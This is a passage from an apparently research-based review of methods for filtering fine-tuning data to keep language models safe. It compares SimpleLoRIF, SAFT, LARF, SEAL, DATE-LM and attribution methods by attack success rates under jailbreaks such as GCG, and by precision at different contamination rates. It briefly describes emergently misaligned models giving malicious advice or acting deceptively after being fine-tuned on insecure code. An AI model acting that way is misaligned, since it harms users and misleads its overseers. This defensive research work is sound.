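SimpleLoRIF had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is Qwen's relative drop under GCG, from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B had a larger relative reduction of 40%, but this was only 4.7 points, and random removal alone achieved a 2-point reduction. Under ActorBreaker, the reductions ranged from 3.0 to 6.7 points. Most of the attacks that worked before filtering therefore still worked afterwards.

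Random removal did not lower the GCG rate for the three small models, whereas training on less data made models safer in the experiments of Bach and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues. The difference is probably due to training length. Reddy and colleagues give a single length, 2,297 steps, so their runs on filtered data presumably lasted as long as the others. If so, the improvement from filtering must come from the choice of examples rather than from shorter training. They do not compare the results with the models before fine-tuning, though, so it is unclear how much of the safety erosion the filter prevented.

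Filtering largely preserved task performance. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy went from 68.5% without the filter to 67.5% with it on GSM8K, from 40.0% to 41.7% on the harder MATH problems, and from 45.1% to 45.9% on medical exam questions. Qwen's maths scores rose by more than 5 points, but its unfiltered runs varied a great deal, and removing examples at random produced much of the gain on MATH. The filtered models also did not become safer by refusing everything. On a test of needless refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 66.5% of harmless requests with the filter and 68.6% without it, while Olmo refused slightly more with the filter (51.1%) than without it (49.5%).

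Reddy and colleagues also varied the share of data they removed before fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B. These are the GCG rates:

| Share removed | LLM judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge was Qwen3-8B, which rated each example's content from 0 (safe) to 5. Its results when removing 20% of the data understate how well it can filter. It broke ties between equally rated examples at random, and it removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three quite different maths collections, which suggests that it had run out of examples it rated unsafe and filled the rest of the quota at random. At 10%, its best setting, it was only 1.3 points behind SimpleLoRIF, about the size of the standard errors. SimpleLoRIF's clearer advantage was that safety kept improving when it removed another 10% of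 the data.

### What SimpleLoRIF removed

The removed examples differ from the long, list-style answers that LARF and DataShield rank as riskiest. They were at least 20% shorter than the kept examples in six of Tulu 3's 11 main collections, and longer in only two. In one maths collection, SimpleLoRIF removed examples containing a Python error message 1.71 times as often as the average example. In another collection, it removed requests to write a Python function 1.74 times as often, but kept most calculus and differential equations problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns only suggestive.

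The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the two collections in Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests. Some of these were refusals. One removed example turned down a request about illegal pornography with a one-sentence apology, while a kept one turned down a request about dogfighting and offered to help with legal activities involving dogs. SimpleLoRIF uses only harmful references, so a refusal can score highly because its prompt resembles the prompts in those references. Losing too many refusals could be one reason the ASR rose again when the researchers removed 40% of the data. Reddy and colleagues attribute the rise more generally to the filter starting to remove data that supports safety.

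### Scoring with a smaller model

SafeTulu shows that scores from a small proxy model can be useful for other model families and for a model 13 times larger. The scores may be less effective outside the proxy's family. Among the small models, the relative reduction in the GCG rate was largest for Qwen (22%), which belongs to the same family as the proxy, followed by Llama (20%) and Olmo (14%), but with only three models that order could be chance. In the maths test, Reddy and colleagues found that a smaller scoring model lost too much quality, yet they built SafeTulu with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. They did not build a version with a larger scoring model, which would show how much safety is lost by using the small one.

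The SEAL experiments that varied the share of RedOrca also used smaller proxy models to select data for Merlinite-7B. When 80% of the data was kept, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) gave a larger safety gain than Pythia-2.8B. Shen and colleagues conclude that data selected with one model is useful for others. However, the Phi-3-mini figures exactly match the averages of SEAL's main results for Merlinite, so those results may come from the same proxy. If so, the experiments never used Merlinite to select its own data, and they cannot show how much is lost by using a proxy.

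The evidence from larger models is mixed. Li and colleagues, who developed LARF, compared it with random selection on three models in a transfer test on medical questions. LARF lowered the ASR of Qwen2.5-72B from 26.25% to 20.25%, but it lowered that of Llama-3-70B only from 56.5% to 55.75% and that of Qwen2.5-32B only from 36.5% to 36.0%.

### Run time and memory

The first four rows of the table come from one experiment by Li and colleagues, who scored the roughly 52,000 Alpaca examples with Llama-3.1-8B on A100s. Shen and colleagues used the 112,000 RedOrca examples and groups of four Nvidia A6000s. GPU-hours are the run time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

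| Method | GPUs | Time | Memory per GPU | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | 1 A100 | 0.5 hours | 18.4 GB | 0.5 |
| GradSafe | 1 A100 | 5.3 hours | 48 GB | 5.3 |
| Two-sided gradient score, computing gradients only | 4 A100s | 3 hours | 27.8 GB | 12 |
| SEAL | 8 A100s | 6 hours | 36 GB | 48 |
| SEAL selector, Pythia-2.8B | 4 A6000s | 14 hours | 28.3 GB | 56 |
| SEAL selector, Phi-3-mini | 4 A6000s | 20 hours | 34.1 GB | 80 |
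| Ordinary fine-tuning of Merlinite-7B on RedOrca | 4 A6000s | 16 hours | 27.9 GB | 64 |
| SimpleLoRIF, Tulu 3, Qwen3-0.6B | 8 H100s | 1 hour | not reported | 8 |
| LoRIF, 2.2 million examples, OLMo-3-7B | 1 H200 | 68 hours | not reported | 68 |

The GPU models differ in speed and memory, so only rows that share hardware and data are directly comparable. In the A100 experiment, the two-sided gradient score took 24 times as many GPU-hours as LARF. A backward pass accounts for only about a factor of three. The rest probably comes from handling full gradients one example at a time, which projection avoids.

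LARF and SimpleLoRIF both scored somewhat more than 100,000 examples per GPU-hour. SimpleLoRIF used a newer GPU and a much smaller model, while LARF scored Alpaca's short texts, so the similar rates are weak evidence of which method is more efficient. Given these rates, SimpleLoRIF seems able to handle a million examples largely because its proxy model is so small.

Selecting data with SEAL can take longer than the fine-tuning that follows. With the Pythia selector and 80% of the data kept, selection and fine-tuning together took 27 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping only 20% cut the total to 17 hours, but randomly selecting 20% was just as safe and took 3 hours.

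Shen and colleagues point out that data selection only has to be run once per dataset. With a public dataset such as Tulu 3, everyone can use the same filtered version. Reddy and colleagues released SafeTulu with a tool that lets users choose how much to remove. A company that sells fine-tuning receives a new dataset from each customer, so it would have to score the data every time.

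## Finding a few harmful examples in a mostly harmless dataset

Some datasets contain openly harmful examples, such as a request for help with a crime followed by real instructions. A customer who builds a dataset from social media conversations might include a few without noticing. A person could easily recognise any one of them, but a filter has to find them among thousands of harmless examples. If it wrongly flags even a small share of the harmless examples, the false alarms can outnumber the harmful examples.

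### Base rates and detection metrics

Two rates describe how well a filter separates harmful examples from harmless ones at a given cut-off:

- Recall, r, is the share of the harmful examples that the filter flags.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of the harmless examples that it flags.

Neither rate depends on how common harmful examples are. Precision, the share of flagged examples that are harmful, does depend on it. With a contamination rate λ,

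$$\text{precision}=\frac{\lambda r}{\lambda r+(1-\lambda)f}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 examples are harmful, and that a filter has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the harmful examples and 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. Its precision is 90/585, or about 15%, and 10 harmful examples remain in the data. The table shows results for the same filter on datasets of the same size with other contamination rates.

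| Harmful examples in 10,000 | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Precision | Harmful left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 350 | 89% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% | 1 |

Low precision matters most when people act on each flag. A reviewer would have to read 585 examples to find the 90 harmful ones, and a provider that suspended customers over flagged data would mostly suspend innocent ones. A filter that just deletes what it flags would lose 495 examples, or 5% of the harmless data. Several of the experiments described earlier discarded at least a fifth of the data with little effect on task performance. The loss would matter more if the false alarms were mostly one kind of example, such as questions about overdoses in a medical dataset.

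Two other metrics summarize a score over all possible cut-offs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it does not change with the contamination rate. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision as the cut-off moves from catching no harmful examples to catching all of them. A random score has an AUPRC equal to the contamination rate.

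AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions of the same filter. If the filter above only outputs "flagged" or "not flagged", its AUROC is 0.925, which looks excellent, but its AUPRC at 1% contamination is about 0.14. AUPRC is therefore more informative when harmful examples are rare, though AUPRCs are comparable only between datasets with similar contamination rates.

### Are ten harmful examples few enough?

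Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 0.3% to 50.0%. They used no other fine-tuning data, though, whereas here the ten examples would be mixed with 9,405 harmless ones.

Diluting harmful examples with harmless ones may protect a model less than expected. At a fixed learning rate and batch size, each example contributes about the same amount to the parameter changes in one pass over the data, however many other examples there are. The harmless examples reduce the harm only if training on them makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and ordinary data often makes it less likely to. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up 20% of each dataset, and found that larger datasets eroded safety more. This suggests that the number of harmful examples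 matters as well as their share.

The benchmark dataset in *DATE-LM* (2025) is the closest to the one in the example. Jiao, Pan and colleagues added fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless conversations, which is less than 1%, and the fine-tuned models behaved unsafely more often than models trained on the harmless conversations alone. Cutting 100 harmful examples to ten should reduce the damage, but a provider has no good reason to assume that the remaining ten do none, especially with a high learning rate or many passes over the data. The number left also grows with the dataset, so the same filter would leave 1,000 harmful examples in a dataset of a million with 1% contamination.

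A second, equally accurate filter could catch some of the harmful examples the first one missed. If a provider removed everything that either filter flagged, and the filters' mistakes were independent, recall would rise to 99% and only one harmful example would remain. The false-positive rate would nearly double, to 9.75%, so the provider would also remove 965 harmless examples. Real filters probably miss many of the same ambiguous examples, so the gain in recall would be smaller.

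### SAFT at different contamination rates

Choi and colleagues tested SAFT, the activation filter that scores examples along the direction of greatest variation in the dataset, at five contamination rates. They built datasets of 3,000 examples from BeaverTails and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. The harmfulness score is the share of the model's responses that a moderation model judged harmful, averaged over three runs.

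| Contamination rate | No filter | Random removal | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.2% | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| 15% | 37.3% | 35.1% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 37.6% | 29.1% |
| 25% | 39.9% | 37.9% | 28.8% |
| 30% | 40.9% | 37.5% | 29.6% |

Removing the same number of examples at random produced between a sixth and a third of SAFT's improvement. The rest came from SAFT's choice of examples. The model's answers to harmless questions remained about as similar to the reference answers as before. The harmfulness score fell in all 14 harm categories, by almost half for terrorism and organized crime and least for privacy violations.

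Choi and colleagues also trained a model on only the examples labelled harmless in the dataset with 30% contamination, as if a perfect filter had removed the rest. Its harmfulness score was 32.0%, slightly worse than the 29.6% with SAFT. Yet with the 59% recall and 54% precision reported at this contamination rate, SAFT would have removed about 530 harmful and 450 harmless examples and left 370 harmful ones in the data. Choi and colleagues conclude that some examples labelled harmless also erode safety and that SAFT removes some of them.

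The result also limits what the experiment can show about detection, because a perfect filter lowered the harmfulness score by only 8.9 points compared with no filter. Most of the measured harmfulness therefore did not depend on the openly harmful examples.

None of these tests involved rare harmful examples. At the accuracy above, SAFT's false-positive rate was about 21%. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, SAFT would remove 59 of the harmful examples and more than 2,100 harmless ones.

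SAFT would probably be less accurate when harmful examples are rare, because it relies on harmfulness being the main difference between examples. If the harmful and harmless examples lie an average distance d apart along some direction, that difference contributes λ(1 − λ)d² to the variance, where λ is the harmful fraction. λ(1 − λ) is 0.21 at 30% contamination and 0.0099 at 1%, about 21 times smaller. At 1%, the direction of greatest variation would more likely reflect topic or format.

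### Tracing unsafe behaviour back to the data

A defender can look for training examples that resemble a few known unsafe ones, instead of relying on the dataset's own variation. This approach uses data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a given model output. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* as an alternative to moderation classifiers, which take a lot of compute to train and recognise only the kinds of harm in a predefined list. They first called their method DABUF.

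One way to look for harmful training examples is to search for those whose gradients or activations are most similar to those of harmful outputs from the fine-tuned model. Pan and colleagues found that raw unsafe outputs make poor targets for this search. Their revised paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, explains that an unsafe text contains a few critical tokens that make it unsafe and many neutral ones, such as common words and harmless facts, which add noise to the text's overall representation.

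Suppose a text is represented by the average of its 100 token vectors. In the target, ten critical tokens point in a direction u and 90 neutral tokens point in a perpendicular direction n, so the average is 0.1u + 0.9n. The table compares the target with two invented training examples. The unsafe one has the same critical content, but its surrounding text is different and points in a third direction m.

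| Training example | Representation | Similarity to the raw target | Similarity with critical tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, same everyday content | n | 0.99 | 0 |
| Unsafe, different everyday content | 0.1u + 0.9m | 0.01 | 1 |

With the raw target, the harmless example ranks far above the unsafe one. Denoising only the target would correct the order, but the unsafe example's similarity would be just 0.11 because its own neutral tokens still dominate, so it makes sense to denoise the training examples too.

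The original method used a moderation classifier to pick out a small set of clearly unsafe training examples, which replaced the raw outputs as targets. The classifier only has to find a few examples correctly, since attribution is used to search for others like them. The revised version, Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), reduces the influence of neutral tokens in both the targets and the training data.

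Pan and colleagues compared their approach, DRA, with the moderation classifiers Llama Guard and WildGuard. They report in the revised paper that DRA outperformed the leading detectors, most of which are moderation classifiers, at filtering jailbreak data and detecting gender bias. A classifier trained on dangerous requests may not cover problems such as gender bias.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* also finds that attribution based on parameter gradients is too noisy. Its method uses activations and their gradients instead, and can trace a harmful output to particular tokens in the training data.

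### The DATE-LM benchmark

Jiao and colleagues tested several attribution methods and moderation classifiers on the same data. Each test combined 10,000 harmless examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, with fewer than 100 unsafe examples from one of three safety datasets. The attribution methods used other examples from the same safety dataset as references.

In the harder version of the test, the harmless data also includes safe responses to toxic prompts, such as refusals. Developers often add such examples to keep a model safe, so a filter should leave them in. The table gives the AUPRC averaged over the three safety datasets. Random scores would get an AUPRC below 0.01. The last four methods used Llama-3.1-8B to score examples.

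| Method | Standard version | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| GradSafe | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |

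Activation similarity was almost perfect in the standard version, but adding safe refusals reduced its AUPRC to 0.585. The gradient methods also dropped sharply, while Llama Guard and WildGuard barely changed. Jiao and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the 100 examples each attribution method ranked as most unsafe were safe refusals. They conclude that these methods are very sensitive to style, even when two texts differ in intent. The near-perfect score in the standard version therefore probably came partly from telling toxic conversations apart from UltraChat's ordinary ones.

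The same thing happened with SimpleLoRIF, which also compares examples only with unsafe references.

GradSafe's identical scores are harder to explain. Because it ignores the response, the added refusals should have lowered its AUPRC.

Larger scoring models did not consistently help. In the standard version, LESS scored 0.704 with Pythia-1B and 0.627 with Llama-3.1-8B. Cosine similarity outperformed dot products for all three scoring models, which agrees with the earlier evidence for normalizing gradients.

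DATE-LM and the work on DABUF, which share two researchers (Yijun Pan and Jiaqi Ma), do not necessarily conflict. DATE-LM did not test the denoised method, and its results for older attribution methods show why denoising might be needed. Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, which improved its safety. Even an imperfect ranking can therefore help when the filter removes only the highest-ranked examples.

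### Setting a cut-off when the contamination rate is unknown

Removing a fixed share of the data is the simplest rule, but when harmful examples are rare, it removes mostly harmless ones. If a filter drops the 20% of examples ranked most harmful from a dataset of 10,000, and only 100 are harmful, at least 1,900 of the removed examples are harmless. If the customer's data is clean, the filter removes 2,000 harmless examples.

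Choi and colleagues instead set SAFT's threshold using 100 labelled held-out examples. A defender can then raise the threshold to remove fewer examples with higher precision, or lower it to remove more. Lowering it until SAFT discarded more than half the data reduced the harmfulness score at 30% contamination from 29.6% to 26.3%. The helpfulness measure stayed above 0.50 throughout.

SAFT was also tested on 3,000 dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, whose contamination rate was unknown, reusing BeaverTails examples to set the threshold. Fine-tuning without a filter gave a harmfulness score of 18.7%, compared with 16.3% after random removal and 14.8% after filtering with SAFT. The threshold still worked on the new dataset, although random removal achieved about 60% of SAFT's reduction in harmfulness.

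A labelled sample is much less useful when few of the dataset's examples are harmful. If 1% of a dataset is harmful, a random sample of 100 examples contains one harmful example on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. A defender would have to collect known harmful examples separately, and these might not resemble the ones in the customer's data.

Harmless examples are easier to collect than harmful ones. A provider could score 1,000 known harmless examples and set the cut-off at the tenth-highest score, which fixes the false-positive rate at about 1%. The provider wouldn't need to know the contamination rate, and a clean dataset of 10,000 would lose about 100 examples instead of 2,000. But this method doesn't guarantee any particular recall, and it works only if the known harmless examples resemble the customer's data.

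It is also possible to estimate the contamination rate from the share of examples that a filter flags, q. Since q = λr + (1 − λ)f,

$$\lambda=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

If the false-positive rate on this customer's data is 5%, as assumed, the filter flags 5.85% of the 10,000 examples, and the estimate of λ is correct at 1%. If the rate is actually 6%, the estimate rises to 2.2%, and if it is 4%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. An error of one percentage point in the assumed rate can therefore hide the harmful examples completely or double their apparent number.

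*GradShield* (2026) gives each example a Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score (FIHS) and filters with a threshold that adapts to the data, without prior knowledge of how harmfulness is distributed. The score approximates a leave-one-out comparison, which measures the difference in safety between fine-tuning the model with and without that example. The exact comparison would take 10,001 fine-tuning runs for 10,000 examples, but computing the approximate scores takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning. In tests with different proportions of harmful examples and levels of harmfulness, *GradShield* kept the ASR under 6%, did better than the other filters, and preserved performance on the user's task.

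That result depends on both the score and the threshold. Any rule that sets a threshold from unlabelled scores works best when the harmful examples form a separate group. In the example above, 495 harmless examples score as high as the 90 harmful ones that the filter catches, so the scores would show no clear gap between the two groups. When harmful examples are rare, the quality of the score probably matters more than the method of setting the threshold.

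### When a moderation classifier is enough

If the harm is visible in the text and belongs to a category the classifier covers, a good moderation classifier is probably the best choice. In the harder version of DATE-LM, WildGuard and Llama Guard beat every attribution method in the benchmark. They also need no reference examples from the provider and no access to the fine-tuned model. The choice of classifier matters, since AUPRCs in the standard version ranged from 0.269 to 0.827. Fine-tuning the classifier on similar data can also help. Ham and colleagues did this with Llama Guard, and the resulting filter kept their model's ASR below 2% even when half the data was harmful.

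The classifier should read the prompt and response together. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for a script to exploit vulnerabilities in an FBI database. A guardrail model flagged the request as unsafe but passed the response, which began by offering a sample Python script. A classifier that read only responses would have kept this example. Reading only prompts would have caught it, but would also have removed examples in which the model refuses a harmful request.

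A moderation classifier is not enough when the harm falls outside its categories. In that case, attribution from a few known harmful examples may work better, if the defender can keep it from removing refusals. Classifiers also do little about harmless-looking examples that erode safety because, as Li and colleagues point out, developers build them to flag clearly harmful content.

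## How the choice of reference examples changes the filter

A moderation classifier learns what counts as harmful from its training data. Most of the other filters score an example by comparing it with reference examples, so the references partly define what counts as unsafe. Changing the references can change how a filter ranks the examples in the same dataset.

He et al. ranked the examples in Alpaca using two sets of ten harmful references. With references about illegal activities, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring examples asked for a list. With hate-speech references, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions. Both kinds of example can erode safety. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random lists from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 random maths examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of any kind. A filter using only one set of references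 would therefore probably have kept many of the examples that the other set would have removed.

### What each method needs

| Method | Harmful references | Safe references |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided gradient score | 10 harmful answers | Safe answers to the same 10 prompts |
| LARF | 100 harmful answers | Refusals of the same 100 prompts |
| DataShield | 100 harmful answers | Refusals of the same 100 prompts |
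| GradSafe | 2 unsafe prompts | 2 safe prompts |
| SQSD | 3,000 harmful examples | About 10,000 prompts with a preferred safe answer |
| SimpleLoRIF | 43,469 unsafe responses | None |
| SEAL | None | 112,000 ordinary instructions with answers |
| SAFT | None, but 100 labelled examples to set its parameters | None |
| Self-Inf-N | None | None |

DataShield's 100 prompts and the ten that He and colleagues used come from the same source, the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues published in 2023. Li and colleagues took LARF's prompts from 20 categories of another public dataset. Some categories overlap ("Illegal Activities" and "Privacy Violations" each appear twice), but they roughly cover the harms in the three safety tests that the LARF paper uses. A provider would not know in advance which harmful requests its customers' models will receive, so this match may make LARF look more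 effective than it would be in practice.

The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of references, so an average of 100 references has about a third of the error of an average of ten. The error also depends on how varied the references are, and He and colleagues suspect that their ten worked well because they all came from one category. But adding references does not remove a bias that all of them share. If every reference is in English, the average of 43,469 references will favour English text as much as the average of ten.

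SimpleLoRIF compares each training example with the nearest cluster of references, so an example that resembles only the fraud references can score highly. Averaging over every kind of harm might lower its score.

Nobody can check every example in a large safe set. Li and colleagues argue that a set of over 100,000 examples, like SEAL's, inevitably includes some that erode safety, and they blame SEAL's weak results on this. Their figures are poor evidence for the claim, because in all 18 comparisons they report exactly the same attack success rate for the 1,000 examples that SEAL ranked riskiest and the 1,000 it ranked safest. This suggests a copying error.

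### Why both answers share a prompt

Pairing both answers with the same prompt, as DataShield, LARF and the two-sided gradient score do, cancels out the prompt's topic. Suppose that a response's representation is the sum of a part t that depends on the prompt's topic and a part that depends on whether the response complies or refuses. Subtracting the refusal from the harmful answer to the same prompt then gives

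$$(t+c_{\text{comply}})-(t+c_{\text{refuse}})=c_{\text{comply}}-c_{\text{refuse}}.$$

When the safe and harmful references answer the same prompts, the subtraction leaves only the difference in behaviour. If they answered different prompts, their topics would also differ, and part of that difference would remain in the score.

For example, suppose a model represents each response with two numbers, one for how much it concerns weapons and one for how far it complies. Harmful answers about weapons are at (3, 1), and refusals of the same requests are at (3, −1), so the paired difference is (0, 2). If the safe references were instead helpful answers about cooking, at (0, 1), the difference would be (3, 0). The table shows the scores of three training examples, calculated as their dot product with each difference.

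| Training example | Representation | Score with paired references | Score with cooking references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a weapons request | (3, −1) | −2 | 9 |
| History of gunpowder | (3, 1) | 2 | 9 |
| List of holiday ideas | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

With the cooking references, the filter would remove the refusal and the history lesson because both mention weapons. With the paired references, it would rank the refusal as safe and treat the other two examples alike, because both comply with the request.

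With real responses, the subtraction leaves some of the topic in place, because a full answer about weapons uses more of the subject's vocabulary than a one-line refusal does. As noted earlier, differences in length and layout also remain.

### Leaving out the safe references

Li and colleagues tested LARF with and without the refusals in its reference set. They ranked the data both ways, fine-tuned Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on either the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, and ran three safety tests on each model. Without the refusals, the highest-scoring examples eroded safety less, and the lowest-scoring ones, which a filter would keep, eroded it considerably more.

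He and colleagues found the same for gradients, as described earlier. Their activation score used only harmful references, and it ranked the GSM8K maths problems backwards. Training on the 100 problems most similar to the references gave an ASR of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 least similar. They attributed this to activations being a poor predictor of how training will change the parameters. But LARF also uses activations and ranks examples from Alpaca and Dolly in the right order, so the lack of safe references may be part of the cause.

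SafeTulu is a partial exception. Reddy and colleagues found that filtering with SimpleLoRIF, which used only unsafe responses as references, gave safer models than filtering with the two-sided gradient score, which used both an unsafe and a safe response to each SafeRLHF prompt. The two methods also differ in how much of each example they use, so this comparison doesn't show whether safe references help. Reddy and colleagues did not test SimpleLoRIF with safe references added, which would show this.

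### References from a misbehaving model

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious advice or act deceptively on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues used this effect to test whether gradients can connect training data to harmful behavior that doesn't resemble it. They used two models already fine-tuned this way, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and one on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct.

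1. They asked each model questions that had nothing to do with programming. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the answers, and they kept only the clearly misaligned ones as harmful references.
2. They computed compressed gradients for these references, for 6,000 insecure code examples and for 6,000 closely matched secure ones.
3. They scored each code example by its average similarity to the references.

They used AUROC (0.5 is chance) to measure how well the scores separated insecure from secure code. They then repeated the test with the original models, which had not been fine-tuned on insecure code, and with the two models' references swapped.

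| Model computing the gradients | Source of the harmful references | AUROC after insecure-code fine-tuning | AUROC before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

For Mistral, the gradients clearly linked the insecure code to the harmful answers, and Qwen's references worked nearly as well as Mistral's own. For Qwen, the link was weak even with its own references. With Mistral's references, the link reversed, and the secure example scored higher in about three-quarters of pairs. A filter using those references would have removed mostly secure code and kept the insecure code. The experiment covers only two models, so we can't tell from it which other models could use each other's references.

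The right-hand column matters most for filtering, because a filter runs before fine-tuning. At that point, none of the four combinations did much better than chance. A defender would also have no misaligned answers to use as references without a trial fine-tuning run. The test therefore supports using gradients to trace harm to its source after it appears, but offers little support for using them to screen data in advance.

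SafeTulu is better evidence for screening in advance, because its references came from a public dataset and an ordinary Qwen3-0.6B computed the scores. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general misbehaviour is more indirect than the signal SafeTulu relies on, and so depends more on the particular model and its state. Model size may matter too. Among the original Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUROC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

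### References that do not match the data

A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical questions while the filter's references are about weapons, fraud and hacking. Li and colleagues tested a similar case by using LARF's general references to filter PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples and compared the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 with the rate after removing 2,000 at random.

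| Model | PubMedQA: random / LARF | Magicoder (code): random / LARF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 29.25% / 28.75% | 28.00% / 22.00% |
| Llama 3.1 | 11.00% / 10.25% | 14.50% / 10.25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 25.75% / 20.50% | 37.50% / 31.50% |

LARF barely helped the two Llama models on medical data, though it helped all three models on code. Poorly matched references are one possible reason, but PubMedQA's answers are also short and similar to each other, so a filter may have little basis for choosing among them. Running LARF again with medical references would distinguish between the two explanations. DirectHarm4 covers malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, so it would not detect a model that had started to recommend dangerous doses. S-BDS, the bilevel method that used clinician-checked replies as its safe data, addressed that kind of harm.

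The examples in SafeRLHF are labelled by harm category, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that a team building a medical assistant could remove only the fine-tuning data closest to references labelled "Endangering Public Health". They tested only general safety, so nobody knows yet how well this works.

The references may also differ from the training data in language. SimpleLoRIF removed English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real user chats in Tulu 3, at 1.46 times the collection's average rate. In Aya, a multilingual collection where only 6.7% of examples were in English, the figure was 1.73. Reddy and colleagues found this surprising because earlier work had often reported that fine-tuning on other languages weakens safety, and they suggest that Tulu 3's data may be very clean. A simpler explanation is that the SafeRLHF references are in English, so English training examples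 may have gradients more similar to theirs, whatever their effect on safety. If so, the filter would miss harmful examples in other languages. Scoring the data again with translated references would test this.

Filters can wrongly flag refusals as harmful when the refusals, or the prompts they answer, resemble the harmful references. This happened with SimpleLoRIF and with the attribution methods in the DATE-LM benchmark. Paired references should help, as in the weapons example above, but DATE-LM did not test a score that used them.

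### Choosing references to fit the data

*Two to Tango* treats the references as something to select along with the training data. Its method, DualSelect, starts from a pool of safe responses and picks new references at the start of each pass over the data. The score of a reference j is

$$a_j=\ell_j-\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\cos(g_j,\,g_{\text{task}}),$$

where ℓ_j is the model's current loss on the reference, g_j is its gradient, g_task is the average gradient of the user's data, and μ and λ set the balance between the two terms. A negative cosine means that training on the user's data makes the safe response less likely. DualSelect keeps the 10% of references with the highest scores.

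Suppose μ and λ are both 1. A refusal to explain how to build a weapon has a loss of 0.4 and a cosine of 0.1 with the medical data, so it scores 0.3. A refusal to recommend a dangerous dose has a loss of 0.9 and a cosine of −0.3, so it scores 1.2. DualSelect would choose the second, because the model is already losing that refusal and training on the medical data would weaken it further.

In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, references chosen this way preserved safety on held-out prompts better than the same number of fixed references. DualSelect still depends on its pool, which came from Anthropic's HH data. If the pool contained no refusals about medical doses, DualSelect could not select any.

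### Testing different references

A careful evaluation would repeat the filtering with reference examples that vary in source, number and harm category. It would also test several random samples of the same kind of example to see how much the result depends on chance.

Few papers vary more than one aspect of the reference examples. He and colleagues changed the harm category and also tried a more diverse safe set. Wang and colleagues computed SQSD's danger direction from two different harmful datasets, and An and colleagues varied the number of unsafe examples behind DR-SFT's negative reference. Zhang and colleagues used one set of 100 pairs for DataShield. Reddy and colleagues list their reliance on a single reference set as a limitation, and Li and colleagues leave the best choice of references to future work. The random seeds in these papers usually vary the fine-tuning run but not the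 references, as with the five seeds used by He and colleagues and the three used by Reddy and colleagues.

Results for the two-sided gradient score suggest that the choice of references could have a large effect. When Li and colleagues used the score with LARF's references, Llama 3 had an ASR of 4.25% on DirectHarm4 after training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples ranked safest. Zhang and colleagues report 30.00% for the same model, dataset and test. LARF's own result was similar in the two papers (0.75% and 1.25%). Different references could explain the gap between 4.25% and 30.00%, but so could other differences between the experiments, such as the batch size.

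A defender can check for this problem before any fine-tuning by comparing the examples each reference set would remove. Suppose two reference sets each remove 2,000 of 10,000 examples. If the two removal lists were unrelated, about 400 examples would be on both by chance. If 1,800 are on both, the choice of references hardly matters. If only 600 are, the filter depends heavily on the references, and the defender needs to fine-tune on both versions of the data to find out which is safer.

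## Measured safety gains and losses in task performance

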